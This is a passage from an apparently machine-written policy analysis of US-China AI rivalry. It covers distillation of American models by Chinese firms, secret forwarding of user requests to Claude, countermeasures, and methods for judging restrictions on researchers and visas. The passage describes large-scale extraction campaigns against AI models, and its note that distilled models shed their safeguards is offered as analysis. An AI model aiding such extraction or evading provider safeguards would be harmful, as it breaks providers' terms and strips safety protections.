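The case against restriction came largely from small companies. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July nearly 200 American startups and other firms, including the investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, urged President Trump not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. They wrote that a broad ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026),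 called the lawmakers' inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Both objectors have an interest in the outcome, but the point about cost is hard to dismiss when the chairs themselves say that the United States has no competitive alternative. The startups were also opposing something broader than the chairs later proposed. Under the November recommendations, Airbnb could keep its customer-service assistant, but a software contractor whose programmers use Composer 2 on a government project might need a waiver, and the chairs want waivers to be narrow. Recording which models companies use would be cheaper than a ban, and the government would learn from the records which bans were worth having.

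### Training on another model's answers

A developer doesn't need a model's weights to learn from it. In distillation, a "teacher" model answers a set of questions and a "student" trains on the answers. If the teacher answers question *x* with the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next word. This is the formula for ordinary language-model training, except that a model wrote the text. Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, so a law against the technique would hit legitimate work everywhere. The dispute is about permission.

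How much ability a model gains from training on another model's answers depends on what it can already do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the trained models' answers, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

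Later experiments with stronger student models and worked-out reasoning gave much better results. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. It then solved 15 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, up from 8.

The most useful comparison is in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and another by distillation, using R1's answers as training data. On the same mathematics competition, the first averaged 47.0 percent, the distilled model 72.6 percent and R1 79.8 percent. Distillation therefore closed 78 percent of the gap between the first model and R1. Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones.

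None of these experiments shows how much of the ability of a frontier model such as Kimi K3 comes from American teacher models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and the ability to carry out tasks, using fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected. Anthropic gives no scores, and it has a commercial interest in the result. It also warns that the student model doesn't acquire its safeguards along with the abilities.

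### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and broke the American companies' terms of use. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired this way.

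Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for a later version of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they make it harder to rely on the agencies' account of which models were used to train which.

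Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven, totalling about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of these, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for 12.1 million in two weeks. Part of the increase may come from better detection.

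If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 46 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2. That small share could still matter a great deal, since the *s1* experiment nearly doubled a score with 1,000 examples.

China rejects the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 9 September that the country's progress in AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and urged Washington to stop smearing China, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

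Reuters disclosed that exchange in an investigation that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

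An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement. Moonshot's published methods are good evidence that engineering played a real part, and DeepSeek's own experiment is good evidence that distillation can be powerful. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, and only the Chinese companies have everything needed to do that.

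Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If this is true and Airbnb runs one of those versions, an American company is using a Chinese model whose abilities came partly from an American one.

### User queries sent to Claude

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model. According to Anthropic, they included a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military who uploaded surveillance data, and engineers building a system for Chinese police.

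That would be a data export in the opposite direction from the one Washington fears. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven companies named in Anthropic's report, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty as of 22 September.

These accounts all depend on one article, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The investigation is plausible, because exporting any amount of "important data" without approval breaks Chinese law. The choice of targets suggests that the regulator is more concerned about Chinese secrets reaching an American company than about distillation, since Alibaba's distillation campaign was by far the largest but is not the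 focus of the investigation.

People outside China may have a complaint too. Anthropic found that many of the forwarded requests came through services popular in the United States and Europe and contained names, e-mail addresses and company data. A European company that sent customer records to what it thought was DeepSeek may not have known which countries received them.

### What each response costs

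| Response | Main weakness | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Hard to enforce in China, and may not bind someone who gets the answers second-hand | Researchers and startups avoid useful projects because they can't tell what counts as "competing" |
| Customer checks | A verified customer can still misuse the answers | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion of people without the right documents |
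| Limits by country | People can lie about where they are | Honest students, researchers and firms lose access |
| Technical limits | Reduce what a copier learns without stopping it | Everybody gets a less flexible product |
| Legislation | Penalties are hard to impose on companies with no American business | A loose definition could catch ordinary distillation |

Contract terms are the least expensive way to restrict copying. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. These terms let a company close an account without going to court. Further legal action is difficult because American copyright law doesn't protect text that no human wrote, so it is a weak basis for calling the copied answers stolen property. Chinese companies can also fairly point out that American developers trained on other people's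 work without asking. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books (Fortune, 2026).

Customer checks are easier to justify for large accounts than for everybody, because a company that buys millions of answers can cover the expense of proving who it is, while a student with a small subscription can't extract enough to matter much. Country limits are cruder because they keep out Chinese safety researchers as well as competitors, and they encourage people to use Chinese models instead. They can also disrupt access worldwide, as the order of June 2026 did when it led Anthropic to cut off two models.

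To protect its model's reasoning, Anthropic stopped users in October from editing the earlier part of some conversations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Developers who had edited conversations for ordinary reasons, such as correcting a mistake, lost that option too.

The three agencies recommended that companies detect suspicious use, share what they learn with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers is troubling because a hospital or engineering firm suspected by mistake may never find out and could act on the altered answers, whereas a customer whose account is closed by mistake can appeal. Companies should openly refuse service to suspected distillers instead, unless they are very sure whom they are dealing with.

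Congress is considering a House bill, H.R. 8283, that would punish foreign entities for extracting abilities from American models through what its sponsors call industrial-scale fraud, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Limiting the penalties to fraud is sensible because it covers false identities and stolen payment cards without outlawing a common training method. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

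By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Commerce Department's Entity List for distillation. A listing limits what American firms may send to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading what it releases. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and anyone can still download its newest model for free.

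## How to judge whether a restriction worked

To judge whether a restriction worked, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. Zhipu went on releasing strong models after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, but that doesn't prove the listing failed, because the models might have been even better without it.

### The procedure

1. State what the rule was meant to prevent. If the aim was to stop theft, a fall in joint papers is a side effect and not a success.
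2. Choose an outcome that somebody can measure in the same way before and after. Arrests are a poor choice, because investigators who look harder will make more arrests even if crime is falling.
3. Find a comparison group of similar people or companies that the rule leaves alone.
4. Allow for delay. The NeurIPS sanctions rule lasted four days, but any effect on submissions would appear months later.
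5. Count the costs, including those borne by people who were never the target.

The third step usually leads to a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a rule discourages work with a rival country. The affected researchers wrote ten papers a year each before the rule and write eight afterwards. Similar researchers with partners in other countries go from ten to 11. The estimated effect is

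$$(8-10)-(11-10)=-3$$

A before-and-after comparison would give −2, but this leaves out the extra paper that each affected researcher would presumably have written without the rule.

The method's weak point is its assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the affected group's output was already falling by one paper a year while the other group's rose by one, the gap would have widened by two anyway, and the rule's effect is only −1. An analyst should therefore plot several earlier years for both groups.

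The rule can also change the comparison group. If foreign partners leave the affected researchers and join the comparison group, the rule caused that group's extra paper. Without the rule, the comparison group would have stayed at ten papers, so the true effect on the affected group is −2. A second event that hits only one group, such as a long border closure in the rival country, will also look like an effect of the rule.

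### The China Initiative and its cases

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. Its goals included prosecuting trade secret theft and finding "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers whom China had drawn into transferring technology. The department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (Department of Justice, 2020).

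The cases listed in that document are very mixed. A judge convicted Hao Zhang, a Chinese citizen, of economic espionage. A scientist received a two-year sentence for stealing secrets worth more than $1 billion from an American petroleum company. Prosecutors accused a Boston University student of hiding her rank in the Chinese army. But the list also includes a former Emory University professor who left his Chinese income off his tax returns. Even Zhang's conviction is weak evidence that the programme worked, since his prosecution began in 2015 and would presumably have gone ahead without it.

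Prosecutors' record against academics was poor. By November 2020 they had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, none of them for economic espionage, according to a government report cited by the ASBMB, a society of biochemists. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was one of those charged. His laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year later.

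When the department ended the programme in February 2022, Matt Olsen said in his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022) that genuine national security concerns had driven its work and that China stood apart from other hostile states. He promised that prosecutors would weigh a researcher's intent, the importance of what they had left out and the connection to security before bringing charges.

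Pressure on researchers may have continued after the China Initiative ended in 2022. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now represents researchers, said in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations, most of which had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). This is weak evidence of the scale, because a lawyer sees only the people who hire him, but it is a good reason not to treat the years since 2022 as a period without the programme.

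### Did it drive scientists away?

Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to find Chinese-origin scientists who started out in the United States and then left. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

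According to the summary, departures increased by 75 percent after the programme began. If that compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had been growing by some 6.6 percent a year since 2010. Three more years at that rate would have brought departures to about 1,800 in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than the actual number. The programme may explain the difference, but so may the pandemic, better jobs in China and growth in the number of Chinese-origin scientists who could leave. The study can't separate these causes because it has no comparison group.

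Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for them, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to say so. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm. Researchers who think about leaving may also stay, and 89 percent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

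Stronger evidence comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), which used public CVs to compare ethnically Chinese graduate students with others. Between 2016 and 2019 the ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start an American doctorate, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead. The pattern also held for ethnically Chinese students who were not from China, which suggests that hostility mattered as well as better opportunities in China.

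The decline began before the China Initiative did, so Flynn and colleagues study US-Chinese tensions in general and date them from 2016. This makes their result hard to attribute to the Initiative. The early decline is also a problem for studies that compare outcomes before and after 2018, because their "before" period would already include some of the harm.

Evidence on computer scientists in particular is thin. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, found that nearly half had seven years' experience or less, and took this as a sign that experienced professors had been harmed. But the same paper reports growth of about 10 percent a year. At that rate, even if nobody ever left, the share appointed in the last seven years would be

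$$1-\frac{1}{1.1^{7}}\approx 0.49$$

The finding therefore fits rapid hiring just as well as it fits an exodus.

### Did it reduce research?

Several studies use difference-in-differences to measure what happened to researchers who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines a separate set of investigations that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2018, mostly into undisclosed Chinese funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracks funding and careers. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examines Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans.

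| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Affected group relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with co-authors in other foreign countries | Life-science papers −2.1 percent, total citations −10.5 percent |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with three or more papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 who had worked only with other foreigners | Federal funding −17.5 percent |
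| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese scientists in the US | Similar scientists who are not ethnically Chinese | Papers −2 to −6 percent |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | Citations −6 percent, papers in top journals about −9 percent |

The raw averages in the NIH study show why a comparison group is necessary. Citations fell steeply in both groups because recent papers have had less time to collect them. Average log citations fell by 0.96 for scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 0.87 for the others. The difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of about 9 percent, which becomes 10.5 percent after Jia and colleagues allow for earlier productivity and ethnicity. The loss of papers was much smaller, at 2.1 percent. The affected scientists had averaged 5.9 life-science papers a year, so each lost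 about one paper every eight years.

Jia and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that the pandemic caused the decline. It started in 2019, before Covid, and it was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners. Neither rules out the pandemic completely, since China's borders stayed closed for longer than most countries' did.

Funding agencies may have turned these scientists down more often, or the scientists may have stopped applying. Application records would show which explains the funding result. Many scientists also changed topics, which reduced their losses on average but did not help those who worked in the most sensitive fields, were of Asian descent or were early in their careers.

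Li and colleagues found that 92 percent of the affected scientists were still publishing at the end of 2021, compared with 95 percent of the others. The losses were concentrated in broad fields that include computing. In AI, though, some of those who stopped publishing may have joined secretive companies.

The same study found that Asian scientists without Chinese partners changed topics about as much as those with them, a sign that fear had spread to the comparison group. If both groups suffered, the difference between them understates the harm.

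The decline in American collaborations also hurt researchers in China. Aghion and colleagues estimate very roughly that without it, China would have published 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They describe the national effect as modest because China's output kept rising. Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant fall in output among researchers in China who had relied on American papers. The two results are compatible if losing a co-author reduces output more than losing touch with a literature that anyone can download, as the importance of tacit knowledge would predict.

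The Justice Department's stated purpose was to stop theft and covert influence. If the purpose was instead to slow Chinese science, the 6 percent fall in citations counts as a small success, though the restriction did similar harm to affected American scientists.

The pressure also did not clearly reduce collaboration in the sensitive fields it was most meant to affect. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, China's international collaboration had not declined most in these fields. The declines were in subjects such as nursing, dentistry and psychology. This suggests that broad pressure is a poor way to single out the riskiest projects, though continued collaboration in a sensitive field doesn't mean that secrets leaked.

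When a scientist leaves, a country can lose more or less than that scientist's output. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, another Stanford brief, reports that the quality of research by returnees' local collaborators, measured by citations, rises by about 8 percent in the year they work together and 15 percent three years later. But CSET, a Georgetown centre, argues that scientists' return to China may not be the disaster for America that many people imagine, because China can also benefit from those who stay abroad.

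### Thefts prevented

None of these studies measures whether the programme prevented thefts, which was the main argument for it. In January 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology and was opening a new one about every 12 hours (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that hacking, insider theft and disguised technology transfer are parts of one Chinese espionage system that the US government must disrupt.

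Those are serious reasons to act, but an investigation does not prove a theft, and the number of investigations depends on how many agents the FBI assigns. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute told MIT Technology Review that researchers know only about the spies who were caught. A fall in prosecutions after a crackdown could mean that thieves gave up or that they learned to hide better.

A break-even calculation can still help. Suppose a programme costs the country $300 million a year in lost research and a typical theft costs $100 million. The programme is worth having if it prevents more than three such thefts a year. Officials with access to secret files can then judge whether preventing that many is plausible, and explain their reasoning to a congressional committee in private. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of a theft. Preventing one theft as large as the one in the petroleum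 case would offset more than three years of lost research.

Random audits would provide better evidence. Each year, an agency could check the foreign ties of a random sample of grant holders, whether or not anyone suspected them. A fall in the share hiding something important would be a sign of success that did not depend on how hard investigators were looking elsewhere. However, the audits would measure concealment, and most people who conceal a post or a payment are not spies.

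### When a company can't get a visa

In the best-known study of visa limits, *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), Glennon examined what employers do when they can't hire the foreigners they wanted. Glennon linked H-1B records to data on the foreign affiliates of American multinationals. After the annual cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, companies that depended heavily on the visas increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 percent more than less dependent companies did, according to the NBER's digest of the study.

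Glennon estimates that a multinational hires 0.4 workers abroad for each visa it loses, or 0.9 if it is among the most globalised companies. The added jobs were concentrated in Canada, India and China, so a policy meant to keep know-how from China could move some of it there.

*Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it an "unavoidable" conclusion that H-1B restrictions don't protect American jobs. The figures don't establish this. If a company hires 0.4 workers abroad, it may fill some of the remaining 0.6 of a job with an American or leave the work undone, and the ratio doesn't show which. Glennon is more careful in her own summary for the Cato Institute and allows that some immigrants may displace American workers.

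A later restriction had mixed results. In research summarised by the Hoover Institution, the economist Agostina Brinatti found that when the US government tightened H-1B policy in 2017, many computer scientists joined Canadian companies instead. American computer scientists' wages rose modestly, but broader employment fell as companies lacked specialists and faced stronger Canadian competitors.

The direction of this effect probably holds for AI researchers at companies such as Google and Microsoft, which already have research offices abroad, but the exact ratio probably doesn't. Most H-1B workers are not AI researchers, and the study covers multinationals, while a startup with no foreign office may lose the person. A leading researcher may also qualify for an O-1A visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no cap. The 2004 cap turned workers away regardless of their value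 to an employer, whereas a rich company could pay the 2025 fee. An AI laboratory might also refuse to open a Beijing office for fear of losing its secrets, even if it could easily hire there.

The visa lottery offers a cleaner test because chance decides which of several similar employers win. An analyst could follow AI companies that entered the same lottery and count their later hires in each country. Under rules adopted in December 2025, applications at the highest wage level get four entries and those at the lowest get one, so the analyst should compare applications at the same wage level.

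### Does secrecy preserve a lead?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A few months earlier it had estimated that open-weight models, including American ones such as Llama, lagged by about three months. Both estimates are shorter than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants democracies to have.

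An analyst calculates such a lag by finding when an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model has just achieved. If the American model scored 60 in January and the Chinese one scores 60 in August, the lag is seven months. The lag can vary a lot with the task. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in the simulated network attack described earlier, but it may be much closer on other work. Public scores also leave out unreleased models.

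The same lag in months can represent a different gap in ability when the pace of progress changes. If all the leading American companies had doubled their speed, as METR estimated Anthropic had, a steady seven-month lag would now represent about twice as large a gap as before.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show what secrecy had contributed, because too much else changed in the same years.

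| What changed | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| American companies published fewer of their methods | Wider |
| The US restricted exports of advanced chips from October 2022, then partly relaxed the limits | Wider, then narrower |
| More of the researchers China educated were working there | Narrower |
| Chinese companies trained on American models' answers | Narrower |
| Chinese companies published methods that their domestic rivals could use | Narrower |

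If secrecy widened the gap by three months and distillation narrowed it by three, the gap would stay the same, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Analysts also lack a comparison group, because no country has the same chips and researchers as China but full access to American methods.

Studying individual methods is more promising than studying countries. An analyst could record when a company first used each method, whether it published the method, and when a rival matched it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 and described its own method in January 2025. Four months is a short time for a method to stay secret, but OpenAI's product had already revealed the basic idea, and DeepSeek may also have had help from distillation.

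A fair test would need many methods, including ones that rivals still haven't found. Companies probably hide the methods that are most valuable or hardest to copy, so a long delay before rivals match one might reflect its difficulty rather than the secrecy. Outsiders also can't count the methods that remain secret, but an independent evaluator with confidential access to several laboratories could keep the record and publish only the averages.

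### What to record before a rule takes effect

Most of the problems above are much easier to solve in advance, since nobody can go back and survey researchers as they were before a crackdown. An agency should record:

- The harm the rule is meant to prevent, the result that would count as failure and the date of the first review.
- At least five years of papers, citations, grant applications and awards for the people it will affect and for a named comparison group.
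- New doctoral students, recruits and departures each year, with destinations and the number of people who could have left.
- The share of grant holders in a random audit who are hiding an important foreign tie.
- Companies' research staff at home and abroad, and the visas they applied for and lost.
- How long rivals take to match published and unpublished methods.
- The rival's use of the country's science. For China, the phrase-matching method of Chen and Esposito is better than counting citations in patents also filed in the United States, which cover only 1 percent of Chinese patents.
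- The dates of other changes that could affect the same results, such as new chip controls, a pandemic or a rival's recruitment drive.
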